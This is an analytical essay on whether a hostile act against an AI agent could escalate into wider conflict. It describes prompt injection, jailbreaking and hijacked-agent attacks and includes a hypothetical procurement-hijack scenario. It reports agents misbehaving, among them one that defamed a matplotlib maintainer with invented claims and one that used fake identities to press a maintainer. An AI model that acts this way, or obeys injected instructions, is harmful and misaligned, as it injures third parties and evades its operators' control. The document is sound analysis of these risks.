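# How one person's attack on an AI agent could escalate into a wider conflict

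## What an attack on an AI agent is, and what escalation means

An attack on an AI agent, or *hostile act*, is a deliberate attempt by a person to damage, hijack, deceive or provoke a computer system that carries out tasks on its own. Most such attacks stay small, as when someone kicks a delivery robot and the company that runs it pays for the repair. But other agents are purely software, and they send messages, place orders and move money. If an attacker gains control of one of these, the harm can reach people who had no part in the quarrel, and they may retaliate against the wrong party or more forcefully than anyone expected. Escalation means the growth of a conflict in this way. There is no recorded case of one person's attack on an agent growing, step by step, into a large conflict between people and AI systems, though some of the steps have happened.

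### Agents, access and operators

An *autonomous AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and accounts, without a person approving each step. PBS News, in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026), describes agents as systems that "work on their own to handle tasks for humans". A typical agent is built around a large language model, the kind of system that also powers chatbots. Developers add tools, outside sources of data, a memory and a way of making plans to the model, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Some agents can also start other agents and give them part of the work.

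An AI agent can act on its own, whereas a chatbot relies on a person to act on what it writes. Malicious code written by a chatbot does no harm until somebody runs it, but an agent can run the code itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, use tools at least three times unaided), change things on a computer as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions. The index uses verbs like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computation, without implying human-like intention or consciousness. The same applies here to saying that an agent "interprets" an attack or "replies" to it.

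Nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a weakness in one of these families may be present in the agents of many unrelated companies. Most of the agents also do not tell outsiders by default that they are AI, so a person who receives a rude or threatening message from one may think a human wrote it.

How much damage an agent can do depends mainly on its access. A company that wants an agent to handle its purchasing must let it use the mail system, the contracts and the accounts. The agent proves its identity to other systems with secret keys or tokens, much as an employee uses a password. Companies often grant agents too much access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an email assistant that can write to any inbox in the organisation. They advise never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for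 low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a limit that an agent paying invoices already exceeds.

The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is answerable for it. It is usually a different company from the developer that trained the underlying model. For example, a furniture maker that runs a purchasing agent built on another company's model is the operator.

### Five kinds of hostile act

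Physical damage is the easiest kind of attack to recognise. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man for allegedly attacking a driverless taxi in East Hollywood. A bystander filmed the incident, which *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) calls a rampage. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a crowd in Los Angeles that surrounded a delivery robot and pounded it, and a man in Miami who tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement. The video, captioned "Protecting the world from AI", drew nearly 2.5 million views. The caption presents an attack by three men on one robot as a fight between two sides.

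Abusing or provoking an agent means obstructing or insulting it without breaking it. Police in Denver suspect that one man has egged cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, about 30 times since its service opened there in September 2026. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the suspect has also blocked the cars with his Toyota and traffic cones.

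Attacks on robotaxis and delivery robots are a limited guide to the other kinds of hostile act. These machines do one narrow job, so they would fail the index's test of generality, and a delivery robot that is tipped over cannot stand up again. The Waymo cars did provide evidence, because they carry cameras, and the police have photographs and video of the suspect. The other kinds of hostile act exploit the abilities that make a software agent useful.

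A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to do what its training or rules forbid. The attacker is the user who enters it, and the victims are often third parties. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker who goes by Trim built a commercial tool that uses jailbroken versions of Claude, the models of the American company Anthropic, to attack computer systems.

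In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent serves someone other than its operator. This can work because text from outside sources enters the same context as the operator's instructions, and the model may act on both. The six agencies describe an agent that monitors incoming mail. It reads a fraudulent message containing text addressed to it and downloads malicious software. The operator has done nothing unusual and may not know that anything is wrong.

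A thief who copies an agent's keys can act in its name without going through the model, so none of the restraints built into the model apply. The real agent carries on as before. The agencies single out keys that never change, keys that several agents share and keys that an organisation stores carelessly. Credential theft and a successful injection look the same to everyone who deals with the agent, because in both cases the requests arrive under a trusted name.

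A *hijacked agent* is one that carries out an attacker's wishes while still holding its operator's access and identity. Security specialists also use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted agent that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

### What counts as escalation

Denver's prosecutors and Waymo disagree about whether the egging of Waymo's cars was serious. The district attorney's office said that without damage it did not believe there had been a crime, although officials are still investigating. Waymo points to cleaning bills of up to $2,000 and to cars it had to pull from service. Such disagreements are central to the theory of escalation, because under that theory whether an act is an escalation depends on what the parties themselves regard as a limit.

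*Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study for the US Air Force (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), defines *escalation* as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a limit that at least one side thought important. If someone who had thrown thirty eggs threw another, that would hardly count, but throwing a brick probably would. A conflict has escalated even if only one side believes that it has changed in kind.

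The study distinguishes three kinds of escalation, which a quarrel between neighbours about noise can illustrate. In *deliberate escalation*, one neighbour cuts the cable of the other's loudspeaker, knowing that this will make the quarrel worse and thinking it worthwhile. In *inadvertent escalation*, he acts on purpose but does not expect anyone to see the act as crossing a limit. For example, he cuts back an overhanging rose bush to tidy up, not knowing that it was a memorial to the other man's mother. *Accidental escalation* comes from something that nobody in authority intended, such as his ladder falling through the greenhouse, or his teenage son letting down the neighbour's tyres after being told to stay out of the quarrel.

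Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats, or a visible ability to make the move useless, may deter someone who escalates deliberately. They don't help with someone who doesn't realise they are escalating and needs to learn where the other side's limits lie. Preventing accidents takes reliable equipment, clear orders and discipline. These remedies can also work against each other. RAND warns that measures meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and that reassurance meant to prevent misunderstandings may tempt an opponent to push harder.

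One kind of escalation can also set off another. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force deliberately raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. The RAND study compares escalation to a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom, where people can slip down by accident but have to decide to climb back up. Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder, and the study objects to that image because nobody climbs a ladder by accident.

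All of this theory is about armed forces. According to the study, many of its points hold for other kinds of conflict, but it predates today's agents by well over a decade, and applying it to purchasing software is an analogy. The analogy is weakest when the theory asks whether escalation was "intended". A hijacked agent is better thought of as a malfunctioning missile, which has no intentions, so the kind of escalation depends on what the attacker and the operators intended.

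### From one act to a wider conflict

Suppose a furniture maker runs a purchasing agent that compares prices, writes to suppliers, places orders and pays invoices. One of those suppliers, a timber merchant, runs a sales agent that accepts orders, reserves stock and books lorries. An outsider gains control of a delivery calendar that the purchasing agent consults and uses it to feed the agent his own instructions. The purchasing agent begins to reserve timber in bulk and cancel a few hours before dispatch. The yard fills with wood that the merchant cannot sell to anyone else. Every message carries the furniture maker's name and valid credentials.

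The opening of this story is based on a scenario in the six agencies' guidance, in which an attacker compromises a low-risk tool and inherits all the powers of a procurement agent. He then changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm, and the logs look legitimate, which delays discovery. The guidance covers the damage inside one organisation. In this story the damage spreads to a second company, and the table traces what happens from there.

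| Step | In the example | Where it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The outsider hijacks the purchasing agent through the calendar tool. | The agent has no power to reserve or cancel large orders alone. |
| Interpretation | The sales agent classes the cancellations as sabotage by the furniture maker. | It marks the pattern as unexplained and refers it to a person. |
| Reply | It cancels the furniture maker's genuine orders and holds back timber already paid for. | A rule fixed in advance allows it only to decline new orders. |
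| Spread | It sends fraud warnings to other merchants' agents, which cut off the furniture maker too. | An automatic limit halts the exchange until people have looked at it. |
| Blame | The merchant accuses the furniture maker, whose own logs show normal orders and a supplier in breach of contract. | Investigators trace the instructions back to the calendar tool. |
| Group conflict | Merchants refuse to trade with any firm that buys through AI agents, and those firms retaliate together. | Both groups treat the affair as one man's offence. |

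In a hijacking, the attacker acts through the furniture maker's agent, and what matters is how the merchant's agent interprets what it receives. Provocation is more direct because the agent under attack is also the one that replies.

All three kinds of escalation can occur in this story. The outsider escalates deliberately. If his aim is to make the two firms fight, strategists would call it catalytic escalation, in which a third party sets off a conflict between two others. The furniture maker escalates by accident, because nobody there intended the cancellations. The merchant's escalation would be inadvertent, since it may have told its agent to hold back goods from troublesome customers as a routine precaution, without expecting a long-standing client to see this as a declaration of hostility. A threat from the merchant would achieve very little, because it cannot deter the furniture maker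 from something the furniture maker does not know it is doing.

Most of the ways to stop escalation early are ordinary security practices. The agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, agents that stop and call a person when a situation is uncertain, and mechanisms that cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An operator can adopt these for its own agents but can't impose them on its trading partners' agents. Once two companies are accusing each other, changing a technical setting will no longer resolve the dispute.

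Parts of this have already happened. Hostile acts against agents are common, and agents have taken harmful action against outsiders, though in those cases no attacker had provoked them. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent under test had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agent created fake online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Earlier that year, an agent published an attack on a volunteer at matplotlib, another software project, after he turned down its code. His refusal was not a hostile act. Agents have also crossed from one organisation into another. *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies* (Zimmermann, 2026) mentions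 that OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People are already arguing over who is to blame, as *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (PBS News, 2026) shows.

These pieces come from separate events. The robots that people attacked in Los Angeles and Denver did not retaliate, and the agents that broke into other organisations were not responding to an adversary. The record contains no case in which a hostile act led to a harmful response, the response spread, and groups took sides over it.

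The history of war gives another reason to doubt that the last steps follow easily. Provocative incidents can sharpen a crisis, but *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on managing the risk of escalation between states, finds few conflicts that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. In the timber dispute, people still decide whether to sue or boycott, but they have already handed the agents much of the authority over the earlier steps, which may take minutes.

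## When one person's act led to war, and when it was contained

Since the 1950s strategists have argued about how a minor incident could lead to a war that neither side wanted. Most were thinking of nuclear weapons, and feared that a radar fault or a disobedient officer might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They described fairly exactly the conditions necessary for a small act to escalate, and their theories can be checked against several well-documented crises.

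### Why defensive steps alarm other states

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, which is the *security dilemma*. The problem is much weaker inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony. Before the First World War, the Germans were well aware of this threat, but the British often overlooked it.

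Jervis explains the danger with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters will eat well if they all hold their posts around a stag, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but he will stay only if he expects the others to stay.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two hunters values a share of the stag at 4, a rabbit caught while the other man waits at 3, a rabbit each at 2, and waiting alone at 1. If *p* is the chance that the other man stays, then staying is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Staying is better whenever *p* is above one half. Now suppose that a man left waiting alone will starve, so that outcome is worth −10. Staying is then better only if *p* is above 12/13, or about 92 per cent. A chance of about 8 per cent that the other man will leave is now enough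 to end the hunt, even if he is as reliable as before.

Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what the other side does instead of acting on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was surrounded by sea and was relaxed about trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and claimed a right to interfere in smaller states' politics before trouble could reach it.

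Two frightened states that keep reacting to each other can end up in a spiral. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes Jervis's *spiral model* as an account of how states that want only security can end up competing, with worsening relations. Each state arms itself, sees the other's arming as hostile, and arms further. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term *spiral model* only for conflicts fueled by misperception, and distinguish these from "tragic" spirals, which come from real competition for security. A government can clear up a misperception by explaining itself, but an explanation does little if the two sides' needs really do conflict.

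On Jervis's account, a small act is likely to escalate when nobody can adjudicate between the parties, at least one party feels it could not survive a mistake, and the steps that party takes to protect itself look like preparations to attack.

### Why haste is more dangerous than accidents

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described the *threat that leaves something to chance*. A government cannot convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because doing so would be suicidal. But it can send warships into contested waters, after which neither side fully controls what happens. The opponent then has a reason to back down, even though nobody has threatened to start a nuclear war. *Conflicts that leave something to chance*, a more recent study, attributes the peace between nuclear powers to the fear that any conventional fight between them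 might escalate without anyone intending it.

Such a threat works only if the danger of losing control is real, so the uncertainty that makes governments careful can also turn an incident into a war. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, looked at how that might happen. Novelists of the time were imagining wars that began with a misplaced bomb or a scheming general, and Schelling thought they had been more explicit than the analysts. But he objected to the phrase "accidental war". "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." An accident can prompt a decision, so it makes sense to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

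In Schelling's view, an advantage in striking first makes an accident dangerous. A leader who sees a suspicious blip on the radar can wait for better evidence if an hour's delay does no harm. But if that hour could decide the war, he is under great pressure to act, and he knows his enemy is too. Each may then attack because he expects the other to. An earlier paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), examined whether such fears could compound, turning a small initial chance of attack into a large one even though both sides are rational.

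The system with the most accidents is therefore not necessarily the one most likely to cause a war. Schelling's example was keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times. Even if this leads to more accidents, it prevents a surprise attack from destroying the whole force on the ground, so the government has less reason to react to an unclear warning. Its enemy knows this and can be calmer too.

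Schelling also saw that it is hard to stand down once both sides have gone on high alert. Whichever side relaxes first is exposed, and the alert itself makes further false alarms more likely. He wanted the two governments to work out in advance how they would stand down together. He also thought it would help to tell the other side that an accident had happened and ask it to wait until the situation was clear.

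### When a limited attack threatens something vital

Barry Posen's theory starts when a war is already under way. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that conventional fighting between nuclear powers can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if no one blunders or wants that outcome. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War*, had made the same case about the seas off northern Norway, where NATO ships hunting Soviet submarines might also have sunk some that carried nuclear missiles. NATO would have considered this ordinary naval warfare, but Moscow could have seen it as the start of an attempt to disarm it, and might have felt that it had to use the missiles or lose them. Posen warned that such pressures could push leaders towards decisions they did not want to make.

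*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) reports that Posen names three main causes of inadvertent escalation: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and military plans that favour attack. All three concern a fight that has already begun, so Posen says little about how a single shooting starts one. He does show how a side making a limited reply can damage something the other side can't do without, and not know it has done so. For example, a timber merchant's agent could do this by holding back one delivery to a small factory that has no other supplier.

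### Four cases

*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, draws on six historical crises and earlier theory to list 15 factors that make an American policy more likely to cause escalation. They include a persistent and intense rivalry, third parties who make matters worse, deaths on the other side, and a reply that goes well beyond a response in kind. The list is meant as an aid to thinking, not a way to predict escalation. When a conflict starts with a single violent act, it also helps to ask whether the injured side suspected a sponsor, whether it could punish the culprit alone, how long its leaders had to think, and who decided to go further.

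#### Sarajevo, 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a 19-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie. Princip belonged to a small group of young men who wanted to end Austrian rule over the South Slavs. Men linked to Serbia's military intelligence had given the group its pistols and bombs. The police seized Princip at the scene.

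Austria-Hungary and Serbia had been on bad terms for years, and the government in Vienna blamed Serbia for the murder. On 5 and 6 July, Germany promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary decided to do. On 23 July, nearly four weeks after the shooting, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to reply. One of its demands was that Austrian officials take part in the investigation in Serbia. Serbia accepted most of the ultimatum but refused that demand, and on 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war.

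The local war began a month after the murder, but it took only a week to become a European one. Russia, which backed Serbia, ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain joined on 4 August after German troops entered Belgium.

Austria's attack on Serbia was a choice. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) says that Austria and Germany attacked largely because they thought events were moving against them and the existing order would not last. They also made serious mistakes. The Germans expected Britain to stay neutral and hoped to keep France and even Russia out, and all the participants thought the war would be short.

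How far Germany wanted the wider war is still disputed. *War and Responsibility*, a book review in the Washington Free Beacon, calls the assassination a pretext and says that the Germans and Austrians deliberately blocked a diplomatic settlement. A 2014 Project Syndicate essay rejects the idea that Germany deliberately waged a preventive war, because key members of the German elite did not see it that way, but agrees that Austria went to war on purpose. Neither account fits well with the popular view that one student's pistol shot started a war nobody could stop. Schelling's point about haste fits the final week better than the month before, since by then each government feared that the others would mobilise first.

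#### San Juan Island, 1859

The Pig War began with a badly worded treaty. In 1846 Britain and the United States agreed that their border would follow the middle of the channel between Vancouver Island and the mainland, but there are two main channels, and both countries claimed San Juan Island, which lies between them. On 15 June 1859 Lyman Cutlar, an American settler, shot a pig that was eating his potatoes. The pig belonged to the Hudson's Bay Company, a British firm. By most accounts Cutlar offered $10 in compensation and the company's local manager asked for $100. British officials threatened to arrest Cutlar, and the American settlers asked their army for protection.

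Brigadier General William Harney, the American commander in the region, sent 66 soldiers, who landed on San Juan Island on 27 July. James Douglas, the British governor of Vancouver Island, responded with warships. By 10 August, 461 Americans with 14 cannon faced five British ships carrying more than 2,000 men. Douglas wanted marines to land on San Juan, but Rear Admiral Robert Baynes, who commanded the British fleet in the Pacific, refused to start a war over a pig.

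News took about six weeks to reach Washington, so Harney and Douglas had brought the two countries close to battle before President Buchanan knew of the crisis. He sent the army's most senior general, Winfield Scott, who agreed with the British in the autumn that each side would keep no more than 100 men on the island. The joint occupation lasted until 1872, when the German emperor, acting as arbitrator, awarded San Juan to the United States.

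Nobody suspected that either government was behind the shooting of the pig, and neither had anything vital at stake on the island, so waiting would do little harm to either. Local officers started the escalation, and one of them also stopped it. Much of it was accidental under the RAND definitions, because an officer moved troops without authority from his capital.

#### Mumbai, 2008

On the evening of 26 November 2008, ten gunmen landed by boat in Mumbai. They attacked a railway station, two luxury hotels, a café and a Jewish centre, and killed 166 people before Indian forces ended the siege on 29 November. The gunmen belonged to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, and handlers there directed them by telephone throughout. Police captured one gunman, Ajmal Kasab, on the first night.

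India and Pakistan had fought several wars since 1947 and both had nuclear weapons. Indian officials suspected that Pakistan's military intelligence service had helped plan the attack. On 28 November someone posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, which was the kind of mischief Schelling had worried about. Pakistan put its air force on high alert.

India's leaders considered air strikes and decided against them. Shivshankar Menon, then the country's most senior diplomat, at first wanted a visible military reply. He later wrote that the government had concluded it would gain more by holding back. A strike would have rallied Pakistanis behind their army, and the militants could soon have rebuilt any camp that India destroyed. India gave Pakistan its evidence, asked other governments to apply pressure, and put Kasab on trial, hanging him in November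 2012. This left Pakistan to punish the planners. Political scientists call this kind of arrangement, in which each group punishes its own offenders, in-group policing. Pakistan arrested several suspects, but the prosecution dragged on for years.

#### Pulwama, 2019

On 14 February 2019 Adil Ahmad Dar, a young man from Indian-administered Kashmir, drove a car full of explosives into a convoy near Pulwama, killing himself and 40 Indian paramilitary police. Jaish-e-Mohammed, another militant group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility for the attack. India was about to hold a national election.

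This time the government did strike. On 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India described as a training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. India had not sent aircraft to bomb Pakistan since the 1971 war. The next day Pakistani aircraft dropped bombs in Indian-administered Kashmir, and in the air battle that followed Pakistan shot down an Indian jet and captured its pilot. In the confusion Indian air defences also shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing seven people. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and neither side escalated further.

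False stories and doctored images spread on social media after the bombing. According to Johnson, they inflamed the public and encouraged calls for retaliation. It is hard to tell how much they added, since forty deaths just before an election would have produced such calls anyway. The government took 12 days to answer them.

India and Pakistan escalated further in 2025. Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

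### What the cases have in common

| Question | Sarajevo, 1914 | San Juan Island, 1859 | Mumbai, 2008 | Pulwama, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were the sides already hostile? | Yes | They disputed the island, but neither wanted war | Yes | Yes |
| Did the injured side suspect a sponsor? | Yes, Serbia | No | Yes, Pakistan | Yes, Pakistan |
| Could it punish the culprit alone? | Yes, he was in custody | Yes, a small payment would have done | Partly: one gunman was alive, but the planners were abroad | No, he was dead and the group's leaders were abroad |
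| How long did leaders have? | Almost four weeks before the ultimatum, then days | Months, as news travelled slowly | Weeks, with no deadline | 12 days before the air strike |
| Who chose to escalate? | Austria-Hungary with German backing, then other governments | A general and a governor on the spot | India's government chose not to | India's government, then Pakistan's |

Arresting the culprit did not prevent war in 1914. Austria-Hungary could have limited its response to trying Princip, but it wanted to punish Serbia. By the time it tried him that October, the war was more than two months old. The injured governments suspected a sponsor after Sarajevo, Mumbai and Pulwama, but not in the Pig War, and that suspicion gave them a target much larger than one man.

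Suspicion was not enough to cause an attack, however. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, faced each other after attacks by similar groups in 2008 and 2019. India responded less forcefully in 2008, although that attack killed more people. The two Indian governments weighed their interests differently. The conditions in Jervis's and Schelling's theories seem to make escalation possible without determining whether it will happen.

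Having time to deliberate did not guarantee restraint either. Austria-Hungary had almost a month, and spent part of it writing an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject.

Of these four cases, only the Pig War began with a private quarrel. Princip, the Mumbai gunmen and the Pulwama bomber all set out to strike at a state, and all had organisations behind them. Someone who kicks a delivery robot or hijacks a purchasing agent for money is closer to Cutlar. That is a weak reason to expect most such quarrels to stay small, because four hand-picked cases cannot show how often such acts escalate. Jervis points out that historians and political scientists study conflicts more than peaceful relations, and the many shootings that led to no crisis rarely get into the literature.

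### The case against accidental war

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, argues in *Wars Are Not Accidents* that inadvertent wars are rare because leaders decide whether and how to respond to each provocation. Escalating is often against their interests, so they look for a way out. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States did not retaliate. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iran-backed group killed three American soldiers, and that April Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel. Neither event led to a full-scale war at the time. He thinks restraint depends on leaders having some channel to the other side and a way for both governments to claim success.

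The historian Marc Trachtenberg similarly argues, in Hal Brands's summary, that countries tend to avoid war when neither really wants it. Brands adds examples of wars that people wrongly remember as surprises. Franklin Roosevelt may not have foreseen Pearl Harbor when he cut off Japan's oil, but he understood war was a distinct possibility. Egypt's leaders knew they were risking war in 1967 when they moved troops into Sinai and blockaded an Israeli port.

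If the sceptics of accidental war are right, they undermine theories of deterrence, bargaining and spirals as well as some accounts of 1914. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, notes that these theories still assume a crisis can run out of control and produce a war that nobody decided to start, even though modern research attributes the First World War to deliberate choices. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), writing about Taiwan, say that governments that overrate the danger of accidental war may hesitate so much that they signal weakness and invite an attack.

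Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "inadvertent". Lin-Greenberg uses the word for wars that break out without policymakers' authorisation. Jervis calls a war inadvertent if the states could have avoided it without giving up their core values. Under Jervis's definition, a war can be inadvertent even if a leader knowingly ordered it, because he may have acted on a groundless fear. Schelling insisted that decisions cause wars, so he would have agreed with Lin-Greenberg that leaders authorise them, but he worried about what a frightened person would authorise with only a few minutes to decide.

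Accidental wars may be rare because leaders who fear losing control back down in time, so their rarity does not show that the fear is mistaken. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Trachtenberg's work applies this to July 1914. Trachtenberg regrets that the Germans showed no real interest in a political solution until the very end. The contributor replies that only the danger of war could have made the governments compromise, so Germany's late change of mind need not mean that it had been set on fighting.

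The sceptics have the stronger argument about who starts wars. Governments took the decisive steps in 1914 and 2019, and the closest of the four cases to an unauthorised escalation, Harney's landing on San Juan, ended without a battle. But the sceptics have not shown that the decisions were good, or that people would have made the same decisions with less time.

### When software replies in seconds

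Johnson thinks AI will amplify older dangers. He expects decision-makers to have more information to take in and less reliable sources, and spirals of action and reaction to run faster, leaving less time and fewer chances to stop them. He also thinks outsiders will find it easier to interfere. In one of his examples, a third party breaks into the computers that control a country's nuclear forces and makes the intrusion look like a rival's work, so the victim expects an attack. Governments have suspected the wrong party before. In 1998, American officials feared that Iraq was behind the Solar Sunrise intrusions into military computers, which teenagers had carried out.

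*AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) describes a fictional "flash war" over Taiwan. In the scenario, China and the United States each have an AI system that assesses threats and recommends responses, and neither country uses fully autonomous weapons.

- **06:30.** A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel and sinks it.
- **07:20.** After a wave of false information and cyberattacks, the American system classifies Chinese military activity as a major threat and recommends a show of force.
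- **07:25.** The White House authorises a bomber flight over the strait.
- **07:40.** The Chinese system, having detected heavier American military communications, raises its estimate of the danger of an American attack. Five minutes later it recommends striking first.
- **07:50.** Chinese military leaders authorise the strike.
- **07:55.** The American system recommends a limited nuclear attack.

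Millions of people die in the exchange that follows. Afterwards neither side can work out why its system recommended what it did.

The story assumes, but would need to prove, that two governments would act on a machine's advice within five minutes. A sceptic could answer that leaders in real crises have repeatedly refused to be hurried. Johnson himself reports a broad consensus among nuclear states against giving AI the decision to launch, and says that better surveillance could give commanders more time to think. The story does illustrate a gap in the argument from authorisation. People approve the American bomber flight and the Chinese strike, so by Lin-Greenberg's test this would be a deliberate war, but nobody involved has had time to find out that it began with a collision between two boats.

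The sceptics' argument therefore depends on the human in charge being able to refuse to escalate, and having enough time to learn what has happened and contact the other side. Admiral Baynes met these conditions in 1859, and so did the Indian government in 2008, when someone tried to start a war by telephone.

With autonomous agents, the change can go further than in Johnson's story, because nobody has to approve the early replies. A person still decides, but earlier, when writing the agent's instructions. By giving a standing order about troublesome customers, the timber merchant authorised a whole class of replies without seeing any of the cases.

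Still, Schelling's reasoning gives some grounds for optimism. Nuclear planners worry about haste because missiles arrive within minutes and may destroy the means of reply. A merchant loses very little by leaving a suspicious order alone for an hour, and in most commercial disputes the operator can do without a fast answer. When delay is expensive, as when a thief is emptying an account, the agent can stop the payments, which protects the owner and harms nobody else.

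The harder cases are those in which each party loses by acting later than the others. Jervis describes one among white Rhodesians in the 1970s. Many would have stayed if most of the others did, but if there was going to be an exodus, everyone wanted to leave early, while property still sold for a good price. A proposed guarantee of fair compensation would have made them more likely to stay, because they would have lost less by leaving last. Suppliers who hear that a customer may be a fraud are in a similar position, since the last one to cut off credit may never get paid. If their agents can act on a rumour within seconds, all the suppliers may drop the customer before anyone calls to ask what happened.

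Governments would still decide whether to go to war, and they might have weeks to do it. But they would face many hostile acts, most of which no person had individually chosen, and would have to work out which ones anyone had intended.

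## How AI agents have answered obstruction and provocation

Most of the evidence about how agents behave under pressure comes from cases in which a person or another program obstructed them. None began with one person setting out to harm an agent. A volunteer rejected an agent's code, three agents received orders that only one of them could carry out, and language models played the leaders of hostile nuclear powers. The closest case to an attack was a study whose organisers encouraged researchers to break its agents. The cases therefore show how agents interpret and respond to provocation, but mostly to provocation milder than a hijacking.

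### The matplotlib incident

Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing charts, and programmers download it about 130 million times a month. Volunteers maintain it and decide which outside contributions to accept. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by one of these volunteers, Shambaugh, describes a surge of poor contributions from people using AI coding tools. The volunteers responded by requiring a human who understands the code to vouch for every new submission.

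In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging services. The maintainers had set the task aside for newcomers to learn from. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. That effort would be wasted on an agent, and the project's rule excluded the submission anyway, so he closed it.

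The agent replied with a link to an article on its own blog. Willison (2026) recorded this at the time in a link post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The article was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's name in the title. To write it, the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information about him. It presented invented details as facts. The agent wrote that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page dates the incident to 11 February.

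The agent listed its lessons in a second article, "Two Hours of War". One was to "fight back" against discrimination, and another was that research into a person can serve as a weapon. The agent described a disagreement over one small change as a struggle between AI contributors and the people who keep them out.

The agent later apologised in the discussion under its submission and on its blog, but it left the original attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. The maintainers decided that the improvement depended too much on which machine ran the code, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone.

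By then the quarrel had drawn in other people. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica ran an article with made-up quotations from him, and later admitted that AI had produced them. Under his own posts, some readers compared the exclusion of bots with racism, and others replied with insults. Two commenters under his third post reported that people had covered the agent's pages with text meant to make Claude models refuse to work, and one of them also mentioned many prompt injection attempts. If these reports are right, people attacked the agent, but only after its article had made it notorious. There is no report of how it responded.

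### How far the agent acted alone

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders to check for replies, and blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

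The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The agent kept running for six more days, and the operator did not explain why.

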